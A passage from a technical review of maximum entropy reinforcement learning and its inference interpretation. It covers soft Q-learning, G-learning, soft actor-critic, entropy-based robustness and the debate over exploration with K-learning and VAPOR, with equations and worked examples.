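and it approaches the KL divergence as η goes to 0. With λ = 1 and a uniform reference, minimising it is the same as minimising

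(1/η) log E_π[ exp( η (C + Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)) ) ]

This is Jacobson's objective with the log-probabilities of the actions added to the cost. The policies are risk-averse when η is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative. As η falls to -1, the policy approaches the one obtained by exact conditioning. This limit gives exact conditioning an objective defined entirely in the real system.

Ito and Kashima's recursion is the same as that of Bhole and colleagues with λ_π = 1 and λ_d = -1/η, so the two theories prescribe the same policies wherever both apply. Bhole and colleagues also cover planners more optimistic than exact conditioning, which Ito and Kashima exclude by requiring η > -1. Bhole and colleagues interpret the recursion as an imaginary change in the dynamics, while Ito and Kashima interpret it as a preference about risk that includes the randomness of the policy.

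Ito and Kashima also prove that in a deterministic system the maximum entropy policy is optimal for every permitted η. This policy acts at random and its cost varies, but cost plus summed log-probability is the same along every trajectory under it, by the identity derived earlier for soft values. Because this sum does not vary, a different attitude to risk does not change how the policy is evaluated.

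*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the result to continuous time, for both risk-averse and risk-seeking controllers. The extension requires a matching condition like the one in path integral control, but the control cost also depends on the order of the divergence, so a designer cannot change the controller's attitude to risk without also changing the control cost.

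The two-temperature recursion also explains when the Bellman equation becomes linear. Substituting z(s) = exp(-V(s)/λ_π) gives

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-c(s, a)/λ_π) ( E[z(s′)^κ] )^(1/κ), with κ = λ_π/λ_d

For random dynamics this is linear in z only if κ = 1, meaning the two temperatures are equal. As λ_d goes to infinity, κ goes to 0 and the expression becomes the geometric average of the fixed-dynamics recursion. Equal temperatures also let a planner estimate z by simulating the reference policy and add solutions together, the two other advantages of Kappen's and Todorov's problem classes. Bhole and colleagues show that all three properties hold for any dynamics when the temperatures match. But setting the temperatures equal is the same as conditioning on success, so if the controller cannot change a random system's probabilities, a planner gets these computational advantages only by accepting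 a risk-seeking policy.

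## Soft Q-learning and maximum entropy reinforcement learning, 2011 to 2018

The soft recursion computes Q by averaging over the possible next states, so it requires their probabilities. A robot learning to walk doesn't know these probabilities and can only observe what happens when it acts. Between 2010 and 2018, several groups turned the recursion into learning rules that use observed transitions instead. Most of this work is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which means learning to maximise expected reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy.

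### From a backup to a learning rule

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, pays c and lands in s′. From this one transition it can compute a sampled backup,

y = c + γ V(s′), with V(s′) = -λ log Σ_b ρ(b | s′) exp(-Q(s′, b)/λ)

and move its estimate a small step towards it:

Q(s, a) ← (1 - η) Q(s, a) + η y

Here η is the learning rate, as in Z-learning. This is the simplest form of soft Q-learning, with one stored number for each state-action pair. As λ goes to 0, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

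One transition at a time is enough because the fixed-dynamics recursion contains a plain average over next states. Take the gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The sampled backups are 0 and 4, and their average is 2, which is exactly the value the recursion assigns. The conditioning recursion takes the logarithm of an average instead, and its value at λ = 1 is 0.675. A single sample cannot reproduce that, because the logarithm undoes the exponential and returns 0 or 4 again. If the agent averages the exponentials of two outcomes before taking the logarithm, it gets 0, 0.675 or 4, which is 1.34 on average and still too high. The bias disappears only as the number of samples per update grows. An agent that puts single transitions into either formula therefore learns the fixed-dynamics values, and avoids the optimism about chance without trying to. (Todorov's Z-learning has no such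 bias because it learns the exponential itself.)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that the sampled backup is also unbiased no matter which policy collected the data. The agent can therefore store old transitions and learn from them many times, which makes the method off-policy. On-policy methods need fresh data after nearly every change to the policy, and this data is slow to collect on a real robot.

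### G-learning and the winner's curse

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used this rule under the name G-learning to correct a bias in ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning takes the minimum of several noisy cost estimates, which is too low on average because the action with the lowest estimate tends to be one whose cost the agent has underestimated. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse.

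Suppose two actions have true costs of 1 and 2, and each estimate is off by +1 or -1 with equal probability. The smaller estimate averages 0.75, which is below the best action's true cost of 1. The average of both estimates under a uniform reference policy is 1.5, which is too high. A soft minimum lies between the two, and at temperature λ ≈ 0.39 its average is 1. Fox and colleagues use this argument to show that an unbiased temperature always exists, but the argument does not give its value. They let 1/λ grow in proportion to the number of updates, so that the agent stays close to the reference policy while its estimates are poor and approaches ordinary Q-learning as they improve.

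Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent often slid into a neighbouring square after its move. When the costs were noisy, G-learning learned values with less bias and error, and a better policy, than Q-learning and four other methods, averaged over 100 runs. Its advantage was less clear when every step cost exactly 1. Learning the value of the uniform policy also beat Q-learning at first, because Q-learning's early updates introduced errors that later updates had to correct. The comparison slightly favours G-learning, since its cooling rate was chosen for each task from five preliminary runs.

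In a second test, an agent walked along a cliff. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and each fall a penalty of 5, and the agent took a random action one time in ten to explore. Q-learning quickly found the shortest path, which ran right along the edge, and the agent kept falling off. With G-learning, it stayed farther from the edge. A policy near the edge must rule out the downward move, so it has to differ greatly from the uniform reference, while farther away random moves do little harm. This is the preference for states with many good continuations, and here it reduced the agent's total penalty during learning. As λ fell, the values still converged to those of the ordinary problem, faster than under Q-learning.

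### A reference policy that moves

G-learning keeps the reference policy fixed and lowers the temperature. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, had done the opposite. They kept λ fixed and made each round's policy the reference for the next, much as Rawlik and colleagues did with the repeated I-projection. In terms of costs, their algorithm stores a preference Ψ for every state and action and updates it by

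Ψ_{k+1}(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V_k(s′)] + Ψ_k(s, a) - V_k(s)

where V_k is the soft minimum of Ψ_k and the policy is proportional to exp(-Ψ_k/λ). The last two terms equal -λ log π_k(a | s), the adjustment that turns a non-uniform reference into an ordinary cost. (Azar and colleagues replace the soft minimum with the policy's average of Ψ, which makes the proofs easier.) The preference of the best action converges to the ordinary optimal value, and those of all other actions grow without limit. The policy therefore converges to the ordinary optimal one at any λ. After k rounds its loss is at most a constant divided by k + 1.

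The main advantage is that independent errors cancel across rounds. Each round adds a new estimate of the cost-to-go to the old ones, so after k rounds the policy depends on the average of k estimates, at an effective temperature of λ/k. In ordinary approximate value iteration, each new estimate replaces the last, and the guarantee depends on the size of the individual errors. Azar and colleagues prove that in their method the guarantee depends on the size of the average error, which goes to zero if the errors are independent and unbiased.

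They compared the sampled version with two standard methods on three tasks of about 2,500 states, with the same computing time and samples for each. The table gives the largest loss in value over all states and actions, averaged over 50 runs:

| Task | Dynamic policy programming | Q-learning, best of three settings | Value iteration on an estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with an exit at each end | 0.05 | 4.08 | 16.60 |
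| Combination lock | 0.20 | 18.18 | 69.33 |
| Grid surrounded by fire | 0.32 | 1.46 | 5.67 |

Azar and colleagues set λ to zero in these runs to get the fastest convergence, which made the soft minimum an ordinary minimum. The large differences came from adding up estimates over the rounds, so they are not evidence for soft policies. The method also drew a sample for every state and action in each round, which requires a simulator.

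Fox and colleagues noted that if early noise makes a good action look bad, this kind of accumulation makes the penalty part of Ψ, and the agent has to unlearn it. G-learning did better than an update of this type in their noisy grids, where each update used one randomly chosen state and action.

### Continuous actions and a network that samples

All of this assumed a table of states and a short list of actions. A robot chooses torques, which are continuous numbers, and the soft value then contains an integral:

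V(s) = -λ log ∫ exp(-Q(s, a)/λ) da

Even with a neural network for Q, the agent still has to estimate this integral and draw actions from a policy proportional to exp(-Q/λ), which may have any shape. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) solved both problems approximately in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, and their algorithm popularized the name soft Q-learning.

Soft Q-learning estimates the integral by importance sampling. The agent draws actions from some distribution q and averages exp(-Q(s, a)/λ)/q(a). A uniform q works when there are few action dimensions. As in path integral control, the best q is the optimal policy, for which one sample gives the exact answer. With any other q, the logarithm of the sample average is biased, as it was for the conditioning recursion. The problem is milder here because the agent can evaluate its Q network on any number of sampled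 actions, whereas the environment supplies one next state per step.

For drawing actions, they train a second network that takes the state and some random noise and returns an action. Training uses a method called Stein variational gradient descent. For a given state, the network produces a batch of actions, and each action a receives a push in the direction

E_b[ -κ(b, a) ∇Q(s, b) + λ ∇_b κ(b, a) ]

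where b runs over the batch and κ(b, a) is large when b and a are close together. The first term moves a towards lower Q, using the slopes at nearby actions. The second pushes it away from its neighbours, and more strongly at high temperatures. The network's parameters then change so that its outputs follow these pushes. Without the repulsion, the actions would slide into the nearest minimum of Q, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains a deterministic policy and adds noise to explore.

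The experiments compared soft Q-learning with DDPG on tasks that have several solutions. A point that could move to any of four equally good goals learned to visit all four, whereas DDPG settled on one. A simulated swimming snake earned a reward for speed in either direction, plus a larger one if it crossed a finish line ahead of it. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming forward, compared with 80% of the DDPG runs. In a maze with two passages that looked alike at first, one of them blocked, a four-legged robot found the open passage in every run with soft Q-learning and in 60% with DDPG. These tasks were built to punish early commitment, so they show that the method does what its design intends but not how often the problem occurs elsewhere. (Acting at random is also a limited way to investigate an unknown environment, which is a separate problem.)

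Another experiment tested whether such a policy is a good starting point for new tasks. The four-legged robot first learned to run fast, with no direction specified. Haarnoja and colleagues then placed it in a wide hallway, a narrow one and a U-shaped one. Averaged over ten runs, it learned each task faster than DDPG did from scratch. Pretraining with DDPG was a poor start because that robot had learned to run in one arbitrary direction, which usually didn't match the hallway's.

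### Agreement along every path

The one-step backup spreads information slowly because each update moves it back only one step. Ordinary Q-learning can't safely use longer stretches of old data, because if the agent made a bad move partway through, the costs that followed do not reflect what the best policy would have incurred.

Soft values remove this difficulty. With an entropy bonus and deterministic dynamics, the formula for the policy rearranges to

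V(s_t) = c_t + λ log π(a_t | s_t) + γ V(s_{t+1})

for every action, good or bad. Applying this d times in a row gives the discounted version of the identity derived earlier for whole trajectories:

V(s_0) = Σ_{t<d} γ^t [ c_t + λ log π(a_t | s_t) ] + γ^d V(s_d)

The logarithm corrects for bad moves, so an agent can learn about V from any path.

Nachum and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, path consistency learning, which trains one network for V and one for the policy. It takes a stretch of d steps from new or stored data and adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. They had also proved the converse, so if the difference were zero everywhere, both networks would be optimal. A second version computes both V and π from a single Q network.

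Nachum and colleagues tested the method on a random decision tree and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding sequences of digits. They compared it with A3C (a policy gradient method with a learned value function) and an improved form of deep Q-learning. It performed about as well as A3C on the easier tasks and clearly better on the harder ones, especially addition. Q-learning did worst throughout. When they put ten expert solutions into the stored data, learning on the hardest tasks improved considerably, with no special correction for the agent not having produced those solutions.

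Path consistency learning works less well when the dynamics are random. The equation then holds only on average over the next state, so the average squared error can be positive even when the average error is zero. For the gamble, the correct value is 2 and the outcomes are 0 and 4, so every sample has a squared error of 4 even when the value is correct. This does no harm in soft Q-learning, because the update treats the backup as a fixed number and moves Q towards its average. Path consistency learning also adjusts the values of later states, so it can reduce the squared error by making those values more alike than they should be. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge the bias and refer to known remedies from Q-learning. They tested the method mostly on tasks with little randomness.

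### When Q-learning is a policy gradient method

Reinforcement learning had long used two families of methods. Q-learning estimates values and derives a policy from them. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more probable. Schulman and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, the two can make the same updates.

The argument is short for a single choice. Write the estimate as Q(a) = V - λ log(π(a)/ρ(a)), where π is the soft policy that Q defines, and put this into the gradient of the squared error ½(Q(a) - c)². If the actions come from π, the average gradient is

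λ ∇( E_π[c] + λ KL(π, ρ) ) + ∇ ½(V - V̂)²

where V̂ is the current penalised cost, held fixed. The first part is the policy gradient for the penalised cost, and the second fits the value function.

Suppose two actions cost 0 and 1, both estimates are 0, λ = 1 and the reference is uniform. Q-learning does not change the first estimate, which is already correct, and raises the second at a rate of ½. The policy gradient lowers the first and raises the second at a rate of ¼ each, which makes the second action less likely. The value term raises both at a rate of ¼. Together, the policy gradient and the value term change the first estimate at a rate of 0 and the second at a rate of ½, which matches Q-learning.

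Schulman and colleagues extend this to sequences of several steps. The equivalence depends on these conditions:

- The actions must come from the current soft policy. With stored data from older policies, the two updates differ.
- The gradients are equal on average. Those from individual samples differ, and may be more or less noisy.
- The value error has a weight of 1/λ relative to the policy gradient.

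The last condition matters in practice. At λ = 0.01, a common setting for Atari games, the weight is 100, while a well-tuned policy gradient method uses 0.5. Schulman and colleagues found learning unstable at 100 with either method. After they rescaled the gradients to restore the usual balance, the learning curves of their Q-learning method closely matched those of the policy gradient method.

In their other Atari experiments, replacing the maximum in deep Q-learning with its soft version seemed to help slightly when the agent received an entropy bonus, but hurt when it was penalized for KL divergence from the uniform policy. These two reward terms differ only by a constant at every step. In a game that ends when the player fails, a positive constant rewards staying alive, which may be the only reason the bonus helped. There were also only two runs per game, so the small gain is weak evidence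 for the soft version.

### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning depends on how well its sampling network matches exp(-Q/λ), which is hard to check. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm, usually known as SAC, that instead evaluates its current policy and then improves it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which followed in December, describes the version that became standard.

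The evaluation step learns the soft values of the current policy π, called the actor:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = E_π[ Q(s, a) + λ log π(a | s) ]

V is now an average over the policy's own actions, so a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of V and the integral need not be computed. V equals the soft minimum only when π is the soft policy for Q.

The improvement step would ideally set the policy to exp(-Q/λ)/Z. The actor can usually represent only a limited family of distributions, so the algorithm looks for the closest member in each state:

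minimise over π′: KL( π′(· | s), exp(-Q(s, ·)/λ)/Z )

This is the I-projection again, applied one state at a time. It minimises the average of Q(s, a) + λ log π′(a | s) over actions drawn from π′. The constant Z drops out and need not be computed. The actor produces each action as a smooth function of random noise, so the gradient of Q can pass through the action into the actor's parameters. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with exact evaluation and finitely many actions, each round makes the policy at least as good as before in every state, and repeated rounds converge to the best policy in the family. The proof does not cover neural networks trained on samples.

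The practical algorithm stores past transitions and updates all its networks after each step. It trains two Q networks and always uses the lower of the two estimates to guard against the winner's curse. The actor is normally a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the state. If two separate actions are equally good, the I-projection onto a Gaussian concentrates on one of them, as in Neumann's cannon experiment. The policy therefore no longer learns every way of doing the task, which was much of the motivation for soft Q-learning.

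### Choosing the temperature automatically

The right temperature λ depends on the scale of the costs, and typical rewards change during training as the policy improves. In the first version of SAC, users had to tune λ for each task, and a poor choice could ruin learning.

The second version asks for a target entropy H̄ instead. The problem becomes to minimise expected cost while keeping the policy's average entropy at or above H̄. The temperature is then the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, the price of one unit of entropy, and the algorithm adjusts it by gradient descent on

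J(λ) = λ ( average entropy - H̄ )

λ falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is less random. For the coin with a penalty on heads, a target entropy of 0.37 leads to λ = 0.5 and heads 12% of the time. If the penalty rises tenfold, λ settles at 5 and the behaviour stays the same. The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be precise in some states and random in others, but all states share one temperature.

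### Results in 2018 and the method's standing since

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with DDPG, an improved DDPG called TD3, soft Q-learning, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs per method. PPO is an on-policy method that limits how far each update can change the policy. SAC performed about as well as the others on easy tasks and much better on the hardest ones. DDPG made no progress on a four-legged "ant" or on two humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly and with worse final results. Automatic temperature adjustment worked on every task without separate tuning.

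On real hardware, a small four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without first training in simulation. It could then walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve to a given position from camera images in 20 hours. When it received the valve's position directly, it needed 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours reported earlier for PPO.

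These results were strong evidence for the algorithm as a whole, but weaker evidence for the value of entropy. SAC differs from DDPG in its random policy, its pair of Q networks and its objective, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of entropy. In the benchmark tests, Haarnoja and colleagues also evaluated the policy's mean action instead of sampling from it, so any benefit of entropy had to come through training.

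SAC has not displaced its rivals. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) observe that most recent work on controlling real robots combines imitation learning with methods such as PPO. They cite the amount of computation required, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation as the usual reasons. SAC is still a common starting point in research. The baseline in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (November 2026) is very close to the 2018 algorithm, with a learned temperature, stored transitions and soft targets, though its target entropy can change on a schedule.

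### Entropy as insurance

One argument for keeping the entropy term has nothing to do with exploration. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that it protects the agent against certain changes in its task. The simplest case follows from the tilting result. Suppose that after the agent has fixed its policy π, an opponent may add an amount Δ(a) to the cost of each action, provided that the average of exp(Δ/λ) under the reference policy is at most 1. The opponent can then make some actions more expensive only by making others cheaper. The worst it can do is

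max over Δ of E_π[c + Δ] = E_π[c] + λ KL(π, ρ)

which it achieves with Δ(a) = λ log(π(a)/ρ(a)), raising the cost of whatever the agent does more often than the reference. The penalised cost is therefore the expected cost in the worst case, and minimising it gives the most robust policy against this opponent.

In the coin example, an agent that always chooses tails has an expected cost of zero, but the opponent can raise the cost of tails by log 2, or 0.69. An agent that chooses heads 27% of the time has an average cost of at most 0.38, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best move against this policy makes heads and tails cost 0.38 each.

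The word "some" in the title matters because the guarantee covers only opponents with particular powers. The temperature determines how strong an opponent the agent is robust to. Changes in the dynamics are harder to handle. For these, the derivation lets the disturbance depend on the next state as well as the action, and the resulting objective uses the logarithm of the reward and adds a bonus for the entropy of the next state. SAC does not optimise this objective. The walking robot's success on slopes and steps is consistent with the theory, but Haarnoja and colleagues did not report how a policy trained without entropy would have done on the same obstacles.

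### When precision matters

Making a policy more random for robustness can lower its reward, and in some tasks the loss is large. Zhang and colleagues give an example with actions between -1 and 1. At the start, any negative action leads to a good state and any positive one to a bad state. In the good state, actions between -0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn -20. In the bad state, every action earns -1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose an action between -0.1 and 0.1 there.

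At λ = 1, the bad state has a lower soft cost-to-go than the good state. Ignoring the slight discount, the bad state's is -log(2·e^-1) = 0.31, because all actions are equally acceptable there. The good state's is -log(0.2·e + 1.8·e^-20) = 0.61, because only a tenth of the actions are useful there. The soft policy therefore goes to the bad state 58% of the time. SAC with a Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO learned the correct half. Evaluating SAC's mean action would not help, because the mean is also in the wrong half.

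Zhang and colleagues prove that any problem with continuous actions can be modified to produce this effect. The modification adds states that leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but make the maximum entropy policy follow any chosen distribution, including the worst. More data or better exploration would not help, because the algorithm converges to this policy. The construction depends on the temperature, however, which must be known when the extra states are designed. In the example, the preference reverses at λ = 2/log 10 ≈ 0.87. At λ = 0.5 the soft policy goes to the bad state only 15% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 almost never.

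Whether real tasks contain such traps is therefore an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall, and hopping. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one.

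SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so this comparison alone would not show that entropy caused SAC's problems, but two further tests strengthen the case. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained a second Q network on SAC's own data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, this network gave high values to only a small region of actions, which included PPO's action of braking and steering back. The soft Q network favoured a broad region of actions that took the vehicle farther off course. In the second test, they changed SAC to use the ordinary values wherever the two networks' values differed greatly, and this mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not propose this as a practical algorithm, because measuring the difference becomes unrealistic when there are many action dimensions. Automatic temperature tuning cannot replace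 it because it applies the same λ to every state.

The same distortion can also help. In the hopping task, SAC leaned forward at a moment when the current estimates of the ordinary values were higher for a more stable pose, but leaning forward led to faster movement and higher rewards later. Entropy thus helps when the policy could easily settle on a nearby mediocre solution and errors are recoverable, and hurts when a few moments require one exact action.

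All of these methods solve a slightly wrong problem at any positive λ, unless the designer wants to minimise the penalised cost itself. G-learning removes the error by lowering λ towards zero, and dynamic policy programming does so by updating the reference policy. SAC with a fixed entropy target does neither. Its temperature may fall during learning, but the constraint still requires the same average randomness throughout, even if the best policy is deterministic.

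## Can the inference view handle an unknown environment? The debate from 2020

A soft Q-learning agent can start in an environment it knows nothing about, but it explores only by acting at random. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argued in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that this is a basic gap in the inference view. The debate that followed produced new algorithms and was partly about what "inference" should mean.

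### Chance and ignorance

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a coin with an unknown bias to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose every bias is equally plausible at first. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the estimated probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.13, which falls to 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000 flips. The next flip is still about as unpredictable as it was after 10. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic, and the randomness that remains is called aleatoric.

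The gamble from the earlier sections, which costs 0 or 4 with equal probability while the safe action costs 1, can involve either kind of uncertainty. Let the agent play ten rounds. If someone tosses a new coin in every round, gambling once and then playing safe costs 11 on average, compared with 10 for always playing safe. If someone instead tosses the coin once, before the first round, and the result holds for all ten, the agent should gamble immediately. Half the time the gamble costs 0, and the agent can repeat it in every round for a total cost of 0. Otherwise it costs 4 and the agent plays safe for the other nine rounds, for a total of 13. The average cost is therefore 6.5.

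An agent that applies the soft recursion to its average estimates treats the two cases alike. Q(gamble) is 2 in both, and the probability of gambling is 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.00005 at λ = 0.1. The policy randomises actions according to their estimated values, regardless of whether an estimate is based on a thousand observations or none.

In principle, the remedy is to include the agent's beliefs in the state. With the fixed coin there are only three possible beliefs: untried, free and expensive. This enlarged problem has known dynamics, which include the effect of the first gamble on the agent's beliefs. With a uniform reference and λ = 0.1, the same soft recursion now gives a probability of 0.993 for gambling in the first of the ten rounds. The recursion can therefore account for the value of information if the state includes what the agent knows. But the number of possible sequences of actions,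 observations and beliefs grows exponentially with the planning depth. As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, this makes the exact solution intractable for all but the simplest problems.

### One unknown action

O'Donoghue and colleagues make their case with a small problem. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or -2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The others always give 0.999. Trying the second action once reveals which environment the agent is in.

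An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The ideal agent tries the second action immediately, so its regret is either 0 or 3, with an average of 1.5. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. It tries the second action with probability ½ in each round until it learns the answer. Its average regret is 2, and neither this average nor the ideal agent's depends on N.

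Under soft Q-learning, the second action has an expected reward of 0 and hence a weight of 1, while each of the others has a weight of about e^(1/λ). On average the agent first tries the second action after about

1 + (N - 1) e^(1/λ)

rounds. With ten actions this is 25 rounds at λ = 1 and about 196,000 at λ = 0.1. Even at an infinite temperature it takes N rounds. (O'Donoghue and colleagues write that the regret would typically grow exponentially at lower temperatures. By this formula the exponential growth is in 1/λ, and at a fixed temperature the wait grows only in proportion to N.)

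They object to the interpretation of the probabilities as well as to the wait. Given what the agent knows, the first two actions each have a ½ probability of being the best, and the others have none. With ten actions and λ = 1, the soft policy gives 85% of its probability to the eight actions that cannot be best and only 4% to the second. The policy's probabilities come from conditioning on an assumed success, so they are a posterior only within that artificial model, not the probability, given the agent's data, that an action is optimal.

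### When exploration takes many steps

The wait is much longer if the agent must choose correctly several times in a row to learn anything. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states with an unknown reward at the far end, either +1 or -1 with equal probability. Each step carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without penalty. The expected reward at the end is zero, so soft Q-learning assigns almost equal values to continuing and leaving, and continues with probability of about ½ at every state. For 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end. Thompson sampling needs 2 on average for a chain of any length, because it acts on the same sampled environment for the whole episode.

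The standard test of this ability is DeepSea, an N-by-N grid in which the agent starts at the top left and falls one row per step while moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. With N = 30, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in a billion episodes.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, Thompson sampling and their own method, K-learning, on grids of increasing size. The learning time of Thompson sampling and K-learning grew slowly enough for them to solve large grids, but that of soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when they replaced the lookup tables with small neural networks. For Thompson sampling, they trained 20 networks and used the disagreement among them to represent uncertainty about the values.

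Soft Q-learning was also markedly worse at exploration in a wider set of benchmark tasks. It did worse on some basic tasks too, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to having tuned the temperature for DeepSea, making the agent too random elsewhere. DeepSea is an extreme test because its small penalties lead the agent away from the only reward. It shows that random exploration can take exponentially long to find a reward, but not how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

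### K-learning

O'Donoghue had published K-learning in 2018, and the 2020 paper presents it as a repair of the inference view. It changes what the agent exponentiates. Soft Q-learning uses exp(expected reward/λ), while K-learning averages exp(reward/λ) over the possible environments. For the unknown action this average is

½ e^(2/λ) + ½ e^(-2/λ)

With ten actions, the probability of choosing it in the first round is:

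| Temperature λ | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.00075 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.999 |

This is the same exponential average that made the conditioning recursion too optimistic about chance. In that case, optimism kept reducing the agent's reward, because every coin toss was as random as the last. But optimism about an unknown, fixed reward lasts only until the agent has observed it.

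For longer tasks, K-learning adds one term to the fixed-dynamics recursion. In terms of costs,

K(s, a) = c̄(s, a) - σ²/(2λ n(s, a)) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = -λ log Σ_a exp(-K(s, a)/λ)

where c̄ is the estimated cost, n(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and σ is a constant that covers uncertainty about both rewards and transitions. (The 2018 version uses n + 1, which avoids dividing by zero.) The new term is what the exponential average subtracts from the mean of a Gaussian estimate with variance σ²/n. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, it lowers the cost by 1 after one visit and by 0.01 after a hundred. The next state still enters through an ordinary average, using estimated probabilities, so the agent is optimistic about its ignorance and neutral about chance.

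The temperature also falls on a schedule, roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. As it falls, the bonus for a neglected action grows, and the agent eventually tries that action. Without the bonus and the schedule, the algorithm is soft Q-learning.

O'Donoghue proves that the regret of K-learning, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, is at most of order

L √(S A T)

up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, L steps per episode and T steps in total. If a state can recur within an episode, L becomes L^1.5. Four times as many steps thus only double the bound, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The best possible bound is lower by a factor of √L in the first case and L in the second. The proof assumes that the mean rewards are bounded and that the priors have a standard form.

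In O'Donoghue's own DeepSea experiments, both the rewards and the moves were noisy. The table gives the regret averaged over five runs, as a multiple of the lowest in each column:

| Method | 10-by-10 grid | 30-by-30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| K-learning, optimised temperature | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| K-learning, scheduled temperature | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| UCBVI, an optimistic method | 37.01 | 7.08 |
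| Best estimated action, with 5% random actions | 31.82 | 6.12 |

Thompson sampling and K-learning perform so similarly that neither is clearly better overall. In a separate test with ten actions and no states, Thompson sampling did best when the prior was correct. When O'Donoghue deliberately gave the actions the wrong priors, Thompson sampling did very badly, while K-learning's performance dropped only a little.

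### The probability that the best policy passes through

K-learning still uses an assumed formula for the probability that an action is optimal. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead start from the agent's beliefs about the environment. Because the agent is uncertain about the environment, it is also uncertain which policy is optimal. For each state s and action a, they therefore ask how probable it is that the optimal policy reaches s and takes a there.

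The question needs to include whether the optimal policy reaches the state. In the chain, continuing is the right action at each state with probability ½, and an agent that samples from this probability afresh at every state does no better than one using soft Q-learning. But the optimal policy reaches the second state only if the reward at the end is +1, and then it also continues. So if an agent following the optimal policy has reached the second state, it continues with probability 1. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's visits have exactly the right probabilities on average, so the old method can be interpreted as inference.

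Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable, so they approximate them with an optimisation problem called VAPOR. Let d(s, a) be the probability of visiting a state-action pair, r̄ the estimated reward and σ(s, a) the uncertainty about its mean. VAPOR chooses the visit probabilities, among those that some policy could produce, that maximise

Σ d(s, a) [ r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(-2 log d(s, a)) ]

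The optimization problem is concave, so standard solvers can find the optimum. In the problem with one unknown action, σ is 2 for that action and 0 for the others. The solution gives the unknown action a probability of 0.44, the first action 0.56, and the rest 0, however many there are. Their true probabilities of being optimal are ½, ½ and 0.

The square root acts as an entropy bonus with a separate temperature for every state and action, and the bonus vanishes wherever nothing is left to learn. Forcing all the temperatures to be equal gives K-learning, apart from small extra terms. Under similar assumptions, VAPOR has the same regret bound as K-learning for problems in which no state recurs.

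On three randomly generated 10-by-10 grids, VAPOR's visit probabilities looked much like the average of 1,000 Thompson samples. On DeepSea, it learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. For large problems, Tarbouriech and colleagues simplified it to a policy gradient method with an uncertainty bonus and an entropy bonus weighted by uncertainty. On 57 Atari games, this version matched the peak score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many frames, and the peak score of an agent without an entropy bonus in about half as many. These gains are useful but far smaller than the exponential differences on DeepSea, which suggests that the difficulty of exploration limits learning much less in most Atari games.

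### What the original construction promised

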